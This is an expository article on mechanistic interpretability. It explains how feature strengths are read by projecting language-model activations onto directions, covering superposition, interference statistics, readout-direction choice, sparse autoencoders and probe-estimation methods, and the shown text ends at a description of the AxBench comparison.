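# Reading sparse features from projections onto their directions

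## Features, directions and projections

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model's working state is a vector of d numbers called the activation, where d is often several thousand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, try to work out what those numbers represent. In one of their simplest and most common tests, they pick a direction associated with some property of the text, such as "this text is in French", and measure how far the activation extends along it. They take a large enough result as a sign that the model is representing the property.

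The test has a long history. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes many studies between 2016 and 2019 in which researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. A model of what an activation contains helps explain why such readings work and what can make them inaccurate.

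### The additive model

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that takes in a text and returns a number. The number might record whether the text is a question, or whether it is about dogs. It depends only on the text, so the feature exists whether or not any model has read the text. The symbol f_i denotes the strength of feature i in a given text, which is zero when the feature is absent.

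The additive model assigns each feature a direction of its own, a vector w_i with d entries, and assumes that the activation h is a weighted sum of those directions:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_m w_m + r

Here m is the number of features, and r is a residual that holds whatever the listed features leave out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the sum in this form, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the residual. People often call such a representation "linear", which refers only to how a feature's value enters the activation, by scaling and adding. Working out that value, for example whether a text is in French, may take a great deal of very nonlinear computation.

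Researchers recover a feature's strength using the dot product, which is computed by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If one vector has length 1, the dot product is the projection of the other onto it, or how far the other extends along it. Vectors at right angles are called orthogonal, and their dot product is zero.

A layer with only three dimensions is enough to show the method working perfectly. Suppose it represents three features, "in French", "a question" and "about cooking", along these directions:

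w_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), w_2 = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), w_3 = (0, 0, 1)

Each has length 1, and every pair is orthogonal. A French text about cooking that asks no question might have strengths of 2, 0 and 5, which gives the activation 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 5). Now pretend not to know the strengths and project the activation onto each direction:

- French: 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 + 0 × 5 = 2
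- question: −0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.6 + 0 × 5 = 0
- cooking: 0 × 1.2 + 0 × 1.6 + 1 × 5 = 5

Every projection equals f_i exactly, and a zero means the feature is absent. Reading single entries of the activation would work less well. The first entry, 1.2, depends on both the French feature and the question feature, so nobody could tell from that number alone which one was responsible. As Shi and colleagues point out, a rotation is enough to make individual neurons respond to several features, and it destroys no information as long as the directions stay orthogonal.

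### Sparsity, and why directions overlap

Most properties of text are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King and aren't part of a clause describing music. A feature is sparse if it is present on few inputs, and an activation is k-sparse if at most k features are present in it. When features are sparse, a typical activation contains only a small fraction of them. If a model represented 10,000 features and each were present on one token in a thousand, a typical activation would contain about ten.

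A layer with thousands of dimensions can easily fit ten features, but it needs directions for all 10,000 because a different ten appear each time. In the three-dimensional layer, a fourth feature's direction would be orthogonal to the other three only if its projection onto each of w_1, w_2 and w_3 were zero. Those three directions span the whole space, so only the zero vector meets this condition, and the zero vector has no direction. In general, d dimensions have room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions must therefore give some of them directions that are not orthogonal to each other.

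In superposition, a layer represents features along overlapping directions, usually with more features than dimensions. Earlier researchers had speculated about it, and Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

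Two features with opposite directions show why sparsity matters. Suppose a single number represents both features, where the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. A positive number means the first is present, and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each is present independently with probability p, both are present with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs when p is 1%. Shi and colleagues compare this with using the dimension for one feature and always guessing "absent" for the other. Sharing gives a total expected squared error of 2p², versus p for the dedicated dimension, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

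It is harder to establish whether large language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks. But the counting argument does carry over. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and represents them as directions, some of those directions overlap.

### What a projection contains

Overlap changes what a projection measures. Let v_i be the readout direction, the vector onto which the researcher projects in order to read feature i. The obvious choice is v_i = w_i, although the two need not be equal. The dot product of v_i with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so projecting the additive model onto v_i gives one term for every feature and one for the residual. Pulling out the term for feature i leaves:

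v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) f_i + [sum over all j ≠ i of (v_i · w_j) f_j] + v_i · r

In words, projection = signal + interference + residual.

The signal is the feature's strength times the overlap between its direction and the readout direction. This overlap is 1 if the two are the same unit vector. Interference is the sum of the other features' contributions, each equal to that feature's strength times the overlap between its direction and the readout direction. A contribution can be positive or negative, so one feature may raise a reading while another lowers it. An absent feature has zero strength and contributes nothing, however much its direction overlaps with the readout direction. Sparsity therefore helps, because at most k of the m − 1 possible interference terms can be nonzero on a k-sparse activation. The last term is the contribution from any part of the residual that lies along the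 readout direction.

In the orthogonal example, every overlap between different features was zero, so there was no interference. The residual term was also zero, but this was because the activation contained nothing except the three features, since orthogonal directions do not themselves remove a residual.

Now we add a fourth feature to the three-dimensional layer, say "mentions a person", with direction w_4 = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its overlap with the French direction is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If it is present at strength 3 in the French cooking text, the French projection rises from 2 to 2 + 3 × 0.36 = 3.08. In an otherwise identical English text, the French projection is 1.08, so an absent feature no longer always has a projection of zero.

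All this assumes a known list of features and directions, but a trained model does not come with one. A popular way to estimate the list is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions. Its encoder projects the activation onto a large set of readout directions, usually adds an offset to each result, and sets negative results to zero. Its decoder multiplies each positive result by the corresponding feature direction and adds up the products. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. SAEs build on decades of work in sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note.

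SAEs also give some sense of how large the residual can be. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE with 16,384 features on one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. Its reconstructions of the activations had a normalised squared error of 0.21, so on that measure about a fifth of the activation was outside the sum of listed features, which is far too much to treat as rounding error.

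### Where the model may not hold

The additive model is a hypothesis about trained networks, usually called the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence for it is that researchers can read and adjust many properties along single directions. This doesn't show that every property works this way, and some seem not to.

The days of the week are the best-known exception. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for clusters among the directions that SAEs had learned from two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In both models they found the seven days arranged in order around a circle, and the twelve months around another. A circle needs two dimensions. If Monday is at angle zero and the days are evenly spaced, the projection onto the Monday axis is 1 for Monday but 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A second projection,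 at right angles to the first, distinguishes those two. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the single strength f_i with a short list of numbers, and the single direction with a small set of directions. The activation is still a sum, and the circle is "linear" in the sense that it lies in a plane.

The weekday circle may not be one two-dimensional quantity. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle at an early layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Prompts that hedged between two days ("usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday") mostly pulled the activation inwards along one day's spoke rather than round the ring towards the other day. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states, but caution that low sensitivity is not yet a proven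 sign of a real state.

A circle can also arise simply because some features tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to compress lists of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. Fixed readout directions still recovered the months almost perfectly, although no two month directions were orthogonal. If the weekdays are like this, they are seven ordinary features with heavily overlapping directions, and the three-term formula covers them after all.

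### Three questions about a reading

A projection can help determine whether a feature is present, how strong it is, and whether the model uses it. These are different questions, and a good answer to one may be a poor answer to another.

Whether a feature is present is a yes-or-no question, so it can often be settled from a projection with a large error. In the four-feature example, the French projection was 3.08 for the French text and 1.08 for the English one, so any cut-off between those values classifies both texts correctly. But 3.08 is a poor estimate of the feature's strength, because it exceeds the true value of 2 by more than 50%. Prieto and colleagues make a related distinction between presence-coding features, where a linear classifier can recover a category such as "this token is the word cat", and value-coding features, where a projection gives an approximate quantity, such as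 an angle or a map coordinate.

The formula doesn't include what later layers do with the activation, so testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention, which means changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with a probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is about to answer "True" or "False". They ranked SAE features by how closely they lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top hundred on the two lists had only twelve features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. These results come from one probe on one model. When the features were chosen on one half of the data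 and tested on the other, the order stayed the same, but the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

A feature can be more or less readable than its influence on the model's output would suggest. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It found that the count was easy to read from the object tokens in the final layer but had no influence on the answer there. In the middle layers, the object tokens influenced the answer, though the count was only weakly readable from them.

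Researchers disagree even about whether models use the circles for calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models do. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B computes which month comes six months after August. They agree that the months lie on a circle, but according to them the model uses ordinary base-10 addition (six plus eight is fourteen) and then converts fourteen to February.

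## Why a small projection can separate present from absent

Suppose an activation contains 50 features, each with a strength of 1, along 50 orthogonal directions. By Pythagoras, its length is √50, or about 7.1. Its projection onto any one of those directions is 1, so the cosine of the angle between the activation and that direction is 1/7.1, or about 0.14. The angle is about 82 degrees, which means the activation is almost at right angles to a feature it contains. But the projection still perfectly separates this feature from an absent one whose direction is orthogonal to all 50, because the activation's projection onto the absent feature's direction is exactly zero.

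The cosine is small because 50 features share the activation, and it would be equally small for any of them. To decide whether a feature is present, a researcher should compare its projection with the values the projection takes when the feature is absent, not with the length of the activation. In superposition, the projections of absent features are no longer exactly zero, so how well a projection separates present from absent depends on how far from zero those values are.

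### How much two directions overlap

In the three-dimensional example, the direction for "mentions a person" was (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its overlaps with the French, question and cooking directions are 0.36, −0.48 and 0.8. Their squares are 0.13, 0.23 and 0.64, which add up to 1. This is Pythagoras's theorem again, and it works for any vector of length 1 and any full set of orthogonal directions. In d dimensions, the squares of the d overlaps add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d.

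In d dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and d orthogonal directions sum to 1. They all have the same expected value, so each has an expected value of 1/d. The cosine between two random directions therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so the average cosine is zero.

In three dimensions the typical cosine is 0.58, which is why the extra feature distorted the French reading so much. In 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical pair of directions is within a degree of a right angle. Cosines are nearly normally distributed in high dimensions, so only about one pair in 16,000 has a cosine more than four times the typical size.

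A model's feature directions could in principle overlap less than random ones, but the average overlap would be only slightly lower. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a lower limit of (m − d) / (d(m − 1)) on the average squared overlap when m features share d dimensions. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the limit corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.0153, compared with 0.0156 for random directions.

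### Adding up the interference

Suppose the 50 active features still have strength 1, but every feature has a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. The projection onto an absent feature's direction is then a sum of 50 cosines, each typically about 1/64 in size. If all 50 had that size and the same sign, they would add up to 0.78, which would be hard to tell from the projection of an active feature. But their signs are random, so they mostly cancel.

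Squaring the interference, a sum of 50 cosines, gives the 50 squared cosines plus the products of each cosine with each of the others. The products are as likely to be negative as positive, so they average zero. The squared cosines average 1/d each. With k active features, the interference therefore has an expected square of k/d and a standard deviation of √(k/d), which is 0.11 for 50 features in 4,096 dimensions.

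The reading for a present feature is its own strength of 1 plus nearly the same interference, which comes from the other 49 features. So absent readings cluster around 0 and present readings around 1, both with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A reading of 1 is nine standard deviations above the typical reading for an absent feature, and a normal variable is that far above its mean about once in 10¹⁹ draws. The exact cutoff depends partly on how many features the researcher is checking, but a wide range would work.

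*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact version of this result. It draws each entry of each direction from a normal distribution, so the directions have lengths very close to 1 in high dimensions. Given the activation, an absent feature's reading is then exactly normal, with a standard deviation equal to the activation's length divided by √d. In the example this is 7.1/64, or 0.11 again. The formula is convenient because we can measure an activation's length, whereas the number of active features and their strengths are usually unknown.

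Rescaling the activation doesn't change how well the projection separates present from absent features, because it multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor (Vompa, 2026, *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*). Many language models apply RMSNorm, which rescales the activation to a length of √d (and usually then multiplies each entry by a learned factor). Right after this rescaling, the example activation has length 64. The projections of absent features then have a standard deviation of 1, and a present feature has a projection of about 9, so the projection is already measured in standard deviations.

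The total number of features, m, does not appear in √(k/d), so the typical interference with 50 features active is the same whether the model represents ten thousand features or ten million. A larger m does make it more likely that some absent feature will have an unusually high reading, and it creates more close neighbours among the directions, but these effects grow slowly. *How much superposition is there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured the overlap between each random direction and its closest neighbour. By that measure, ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions overlap less than 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions.

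### The same calculation in an older field

Researchers worked out this kind of reading before anyone applied it to language models. In vector symbolic architectures, also called hyperdimensional computing, each symbol has a random vector, and a sum of vectors stores a set of symbols. To check whether a symbol is in the set, a program projects the sum onto that symbol's vector. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) describes picking out the right symbol as a detection problem with two normal distributions, "hit" for the correct symbol and "reject" for all the others.

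Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, calculated that the two distributions are √(d/k) standard deviations apart, in the notation used here, which is nine for the example. Once the sum holds many items, this distance doesn't depend on how the entries of the vectors are distributed. Their simulations matched the theory for several types of vector, including ones whose entries were all +1 or −1. They also trained a network to learn its own vectors for the task, and its accuracy rose to the theoretical curve for random vectors but not above it. However, the network had to remember random sequences of symbols, which, unlike text, contain no patterns it could use.

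A simulation in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) compared sums of random vectors with their members and with non-members. The results led to conservative limits of 25, 50 and 100 items per sum for vectors of 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions. √(d/k) is 3.2 at all three limits, so they grow in proportion to dimension, as the formula predicts. The language-model example is well within these limits because its √(d/k) is nine, far above 3.2.

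### Two ways for a projection to be small

A projection can be small compared with the activation or small compared with the interference, and these have opposite implications. They are easy to mix up because the numbers look alike. In the example, 0.14 is the cosine for a present feature and 0.11 is the standard deviation of the projection for an absent one. Converting everything to the same units makes the difference clear:

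| | Projection | Cosine with the activation | Standard deviations from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present at strength 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 9 |
| Typical absent feature | ±0.11 | ±0.016 | 1 |
| A projection of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.9 |

A cosine of 0.14 is strong evidence that a feature is present, but a projection of 0.1 is not, because interference alone gives more than a third of absent features projections of magnitude 0.1 or more.

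How to interpret a projection of 0.1 depends on how strong the feature is when it is present. Suppose its strength is always close to 1. If the feature were present, the other features would have had to lower the projection by 0.9, or about eight standard deviations, so the researcher can safely conclude that it is absent.

If the feature is sometimes present at a strength of only 0.1, a projection of exactly 0.1 is weak evidence that it is there. That projection is about 1.5 times as likely when the feature is present at that strength as when it is absent. If the feature is present at that strength on one input in a thousand, the projection raises the probability of presence from 0.1% to about 0.15%, which is too small a change to tell whether the feature is there.

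### Why the strengths need a gap

The test works in the example because the feature's strength is either 0 or 1, and the gap between those values is nine times the typical interference. Real features may be less clear-cut, but a sparse feature such as "in French" plausibly has zero strength on most text and substantial strength on French text, with few values in between.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the term "alternating interference" for the case where one feature is present, another is absent, and the model has to distinguish between them. This only requires separating high readings from low ones. In "simultaneous interference", both features are present, and the model has to distinguish this from one feature at double strength. Simultaneous interference hardly matters when the features are rare and uncorrelated, as was true of the two opposite features that shared a single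 number.

Borobia and colleagues point out that when there are more features than dimensions, no linear readout can recover every feature's strength exactly, but a threshold can still separate present features from absent ones without error.

The gap disappears if a feature varies continuously around zero. Suppose a model represents how formal a text is, with positive strengths for formal texts and negative strengths for casual ones, and the strengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The projection still estimates the strength to within about 0.11, which may be quite useful. But there is no good way to divide texts into those where formality is present and those where it is absent. About 9% of texts have strengths within 0.11 of zero, others lie just outside that range, and any cutoff would separate texts that are almost equally formal.

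A feature like this also makes other features harder to read, because it is active on almost every input. If a model had 1,000 of them, each with a typical strength of 1, the projections onto absent features' directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.49. A sparse feature of strength 1 would then have a projection only about two standard deviations from zero.

*Some costs of superposition*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concludes more broadly that superposition makes features "more like booleans than like floats", meaning closer to yes-or-no values than to precise quantities. The post estimates how many strengths a reader can distinguish by dividing the largest strength by the noise, which gives about nine in the 4,096-dimension example. But the usable number is nearer two or three, because neighbouring levels must be several standard deviations apart for a reader to distinguish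 them reliably.

The post's own formula predicts more noise, and would leave about one level if the example model had 10,000 features. A commenter objected that the formula gives the worst-case overlap, whereas the typical overlap is 1/√d. The post's author accepted that the two could differ considerably, but expected the qualitative claim to hold. It holds in this example, because nine standard deviations are plenty for deciding whether a feature is present but not many for measuring its value precisely.

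### What the estimate assumes

The directions in trained models are not random, so their interference may differ from that of random directions. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 sets of directions from released models, 24 of them from SAE decoders, and found the linear readout with the least interference for each set. Its average squared overlap exceeded the lower limit given above by about 0.6% to 20%, whereas random directions came within 0.05% of the limit. Even a 20% excess raises the standard deviation by only about 10%, which would reduce a separation of nine standard deviations to a little over eight. But projecting onto the feature direction itself may do worse than the best readout, and an average can hide large overlaps between individual pairs. A single active feature whose cosine with the readout direction is 0.5 adds 0.5 to the reading, more than four times the standard deviation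 in the example.

The derivation also held the active features fixed and drew the directions at random, but in practice a researcher keeps one readout direction and looks at many texts. If features occur independently, readings from texts without the feature spread about as widely as in the derivation, because each text brings a fresh mixture of positive and negative overlaps. If features that occur together also have overlaps of the same sign with the readout direction, their contributions add up instead of cancelling. Li and colleagues show that when an adversary picks the active features to line up with one readout direction, the interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k. In the example, the interference would rise from 0.11 towards 0.78 or beyond.

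The method also assumes that the overlaps average zero. The strengths can all be positive, because random directions make some overlaps positive and others negative. But suppose every feature direction has a component of 0.2 along one shared direction. Each pair then overlaps by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average, and 50 active features give an absent feature an average reading of 2. The formulas of Frady and colleagues show that a present feature's reading shifts by almost the same amount, so present and absent readings still differ by about 1 on texts with the same number of active features.

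A single threshold can fail when the number of active features varies across texts. The French projection averages 1.76 on a text with 20 active features including French, but 2 on an English text with 50 active features. The projection is higher on the text without French, so no single threshold can classify both texts correctly.

The example also left out the residual, which matters less if the residual doesn't tend to lie along the readout direction. In that case, a residual that made up a fifth of the activation's squared length would raise the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.12, and a present feature would still be eight standard deviations out.

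Finally, we have assumed that all active features have the same strength. When their strengths differ, each contributes to the interference variance in proportion to its squared strength. Vompa's calculation gives a variance of (1/d) × Σ f_j², summed over the other active features. If one of the 50 has a strength of 10 and the rest stay at 1, the squares add up to 149 instead of 50. The standard deviation rises to 0.19, so a feature of strength 1 is now about five standard deviations from zero instead of nine. It should still be detectable, although the strong feature alone causes two-thirds of the interference variance. A feature of strength 64 would produce interference as large as the signal from a feature of strength 1, and the weaker feature could no longer be detected.

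Very unequal strengths seem to be common in language models. Vompa trained SAEs on activations from Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba language model, and found that the strengths fell off steeply, with some extreme outliers. Strengths in the vision model CLIP were more even. An outlier also causes a different sort of error from 50 small contributions, because its overlap with a given readout direction is fixed and so it shifts the reading the same way every time it appears. With a strength of 10, the typical shift is 0.16, and averaging over more texts that contain the outlier does not remove this shift.

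## Choosing the direction to project onto

In the examples so far, the readout direction was the feature's own direction, v_i = w_i. This is the best choice when feature directions are orthogonal. When they overlap, tilting the readout direction away from the interfering features often gives a better reading.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional layer has two features with directions w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. If the features have strengths 2 and 3, the activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4). Projecting it onto w_1 gives 3.8, which is feature 1's true strength of 2 plus 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from feature 2.

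If we use v_1 = (1, −0.75) instead, its dot product is 1 with w_1 and 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 with w_2. The reading is then 3.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 2, which is correct, and it stays at 2 however strong feature 2 becomes.

This correction can increase noise, because v_1 has length 1.25. If the residual adds random noise of the same size in every direction, the reading contains 1.25 times as much noise as a projection onto w_1. Shrinking v_1 to length 1 doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

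Whether the correction reduces the error depends on how often feature 2 appears. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, and feature 2 is present at strength 1 on 1% of texts, independently of feature 1. The error in the reading then has a standard deviation of 0.117 with w_1 and 0.125 with v_1, so the uncorrected direction is slightly better. A compromise between them, (1, −0.29), lowers it to 0.110. If feature 2 is instead present on half of all texts, the standard deviation is 0.32 with w_1 and 0.125 with v_1, and the best compromise is (1, −0.71), which is almost v_1.

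Both compromises come from the same formula. Let C be the d × d covariance matrix of everything in the activation except feature i. Among all readout directions v with v · w_i = 1, the one with the smallest error variance is v = C⁻¹w_i / (w_i · C⁻¹w_i).

### What a readout direction has to avoid

Garg and colleagues show that accurate readings require each readout direction to have a dot product near 1 with its own feature's direction and to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. These requirements don't directly limit the overlap between two feature directions or between two readout directions. In the example, the readout direction for feature 2 is (0, 1.25). Both readings are exact, even though the feature directions have a cosine of 0.6 and the readout directions have a cosine of −0.6.

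Garg and colleagues push this much further with a construction in which a feature's two directions are almost orthogonal to each other. It starts from a large set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors: one vector c_i for each feature, and two spare vectors, a and b. It then adds a large multiple of a to every feature direction and the same multiple of b to every readout direction. With a multiple of 3:

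w_i = c_i + 3a and v_i = c_i + 3b

If we treat the starting vectors as exactly orthogonal, v_i · w_i = 1 and v_i · w_j = 0, so every reading is correct. Both v_i and w_i have length √10, so the cosine between them is only 1/10, an angle of about 84 degrees. Any two feature directions w_i and w_j have a cosine of 0.9. Projecting onto w_i would fail badly, because per unit of strength, feature i would contribute 10 and every other active feature would contribute 9.

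The readout doesn't need the 3b, because c_i alone would give the same readings with less noise. Adding 3b shows only that the readout directions can be nearly parallel too. In practice, the starting vectors are only nearly orthogonal, and the construction can multiply their small overlaps by up to 16, so it needs a wider layer than the plain arrangement.

The last section covered a milder case, in which a component shared by every feature direction shifted the readings. Using a readout direction orthogonal to that component removes the shift.

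The construction depends on long vectors. If readings are accurate to within ε for strengths up to 1, then v_i · w_i is at least 1 − ε. The cosine between v_i and w_i is this dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so if no vector is longer than γ, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the construction γ² is 10, so the cosine can be as low as about 0.1. If γ is 1 and ε is close to zero, a feature's two directions must be nearly the same, and different features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

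Noise is a practical reason to expect such a limit. If we choose the units of strength so that w_i has length 1, projecting onto v_i amplifies noise by a factor equal to the length of v_i, compared with projecting onto w_i. This factor is 1.25 for the pair with a cosine of 0.6 and 10 for the construction.

### The best readout for a known set of directions

Suppose a researcher knows every feature direction in a layer. Borobia and colleagues give the readout direction that minimises the total squared overlap with the other features, while keeping v · w_i = 1. It takes three steps:

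1. Form the matrix S by multiplying each feature direction by its own transpose, w_j w_jᵀ, and adding up the results. This d × d matrix is the frame operator.
2. Compute S⁻¹w_i.
3. Divide by q_i = w_i · S⁻¹w_i, a number between 0 and 1 that statisticians call the leverage.

The total remaining squared overlap is 1/q_i − 1. For the pair, the steps give exactly (1, −0.75), with q_1 = 1 and no remaining interference.

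If we add a third feature with direction w_3 = (0, 1), the old readout direction, (1, −0.75), has an overlap of −0.75 with it. The formula now gives (1, −0.29), which has overlaps of 0.37 with w_2 and −0.29 with w_3. The squares of these overlaps add up to 0.22, compared with 0.36 for w_1 and 0.56 for the old readout direction. No readout direction can bring the total to zero, because in two dimensions only the zero vector is orthogonal to both w_2 and w_3.

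When a layer has more features (m) than dimensions (d), no linear readout can remove all the interference. If the feature directions span the layer, the m values of q_i add up to d. Removing all interference would require every q_i to be 1, and they would then add up to m, which is larger than d.

The benefit of the correction also shrinks as features are added. If the directions are random, every q_i is close to d/m, and the total squared overlap after the correction is about m/d − 1, compared with about m/d for projecting onto w_i. With 5,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the correction reduces this overlap from 1.22 to 0.22. With 100,000 features, it reduces it only from 24.4 to 23.4. A feature's own direction is then almost the best readout direction, because interference comes about equally from all directions.

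Shi and colleagues report a far larger benefit, but it comes from shrinking every reading towards zero. For unit-length directions spread perfectly evenly through the layer, their best linear readout is w_i multiplied by d/m, which points the same way as w_i. It reduces the average squared error by a factor of m/d, or about 24 in the last example, but separates present from absent features no better than w_i does.

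In trained models, q_i varies much more from feature to feature than for random directions, which is why Borobia and colleagues found extra interference in their released sets. When they trained SAEs on randomly initialised copies of a model, this variation almost disappeared, which suggests it comes from what the model has learned. A feature with a low q_i has many others crowded around it, and even its best linear readout direction has more interference than the best readout directions of other features.

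The formula treats all features as equally common and equally strong. Borobia and colleagues trace it to a signal-processing method that Capon published in 1969, which uses a measured covariance matrix in place of S. A covariance matrix measured from a model's activations reflects how often features occur, how strong they are and which ones occur together. Researchers can also compute it without a list of feature directions, which they rarely have.

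### Estimating a direction from examples

A researcher usually starts with two groups of texts, one with the feature and one without. The simplest method is to average the activations in each group and subtract the second average from the first. In the additive model, this difference of means is w_i times the feature's average strength in the first group, plus a contribution from every other feature whose average strength differs between the groups.

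The difference of means estimates the feature direction, but anything else that distinguishes the two groups biases the estimate. If the French texts have an average cooking strength of 1.5 and the English texts 0.5, the estimate contains one unit of the cooking direction. Matched pairs, such as a text and its translation, reduce this bias. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share.

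Small samples cause another error. In the earlier example of 50 active features of strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, with 72 texts in each group, the other features don't average out completely. They leave a random error of length about 1.2, longer than w_i itself, so the estimate has a cosine of only about 0.65 with w_i. But this error is spread across thousands of dimensions and overlaps little with any new text, so readings for present features are still about six standard deviations above those for absent ones, compared with nine for the true direction.

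Logistic regression needs the same labelled texts. It searches for the weights that best predict the labels when an S-shaped function converts their dot product with the activation into a probability. These weights estimate a readout direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means depends only on the two averages, whereas logistic regression uses every training activation. Logistic regression can therefore give less weight to directions along which the texts vary for unrelated reasons, but it can also rely on any accidental difference between the groups that helps predict the labels.

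With a few hundred examples in a layer with thousands of dimensions, many directions usually separate the two groups perfectly. The researcher's penalty on large weights determines which one is chosen. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that as the penalty vanishes, the chosen direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups. With two equal groups and a very strong penalty, it approaches the difference of means.

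A third method corrects the difference of means directly, using the earlier formula with the difference of means in place of w_i and the covariance within the two groups as C. The result, Fisher's linear discriminant, estimates a readout direction. If the activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other direction separates them better. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) points out that the plain difference of means is the special case in which activations vary equally in all directions.

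Estimating the correction takes much more data than estimating the averages. In 4,096 dimensions, C has more than eight million distinct entries, and if there are fewer examples than dimensions, it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant to each diagonal entry of C before inverting it. A small constant keeps most of the correction but leaves it sensitive to errors in the estimate of C, while a very large one reduces the result to the plain difference of means.

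SAEs are trained without labels and provide both kinds of direction. The rows of the encoder are readout directions, and the matching columns of the decoder are feature directions. Under the additive model there is no reason for the two to be equal, though Garg and colleagues note that the difference has caused confusion about which is the "true" direction.

The harder problem with an SAE is finding the learned feature that corresponds to the concept. The features that reconstruct activations most sparsely may not match the categories a researcher has in mind. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that split one of a model's features into several, in which case a single encoder row would detect only some of the relevant texts. One decoder column may also combine two features that nearly always occur together.

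### Why the two kinds of direction are easy to confuse

A readout direction can be misleading about where a feature is. Feature 1 adds nothing to the second entry of the activation, and the second entry of v_1 = (1, −0.75) is large only because it cancels feature 2.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. To cancel noise, a decoder can place weight on a source with no relevant signal, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains. A common remedy, which Haufe and colleagues published in 2014, is to multiply the decoder's weights by the data's covariance matrix. Sadeghi and Becker show that applying this to Fisher's discriminant gives the difference of means, up to scale.

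Rescaling the activations also changes feature and readout directions differently. Suppose we double the second entry of every activation. Then w_2 becomes (0.6, 1.6), but v_1 has to become (1, −0.375) to give the same readings. The cosine between the two feature directions falls from 0.6 to 0.35, although the readings stay the same. Researchers often standardise each entry of the activation before they fit a logistic regression, so they have to convert the weights back before comparing them with a difference of means from the original activations.

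### How well the estimated directions detect concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on 500 concepts taken from written descriptions of SAE features, using two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they trained the methods on 144 examples, half of which expressed it, and tested them on about 72 more. To make the test harder, some passages used a related word in a different sense.

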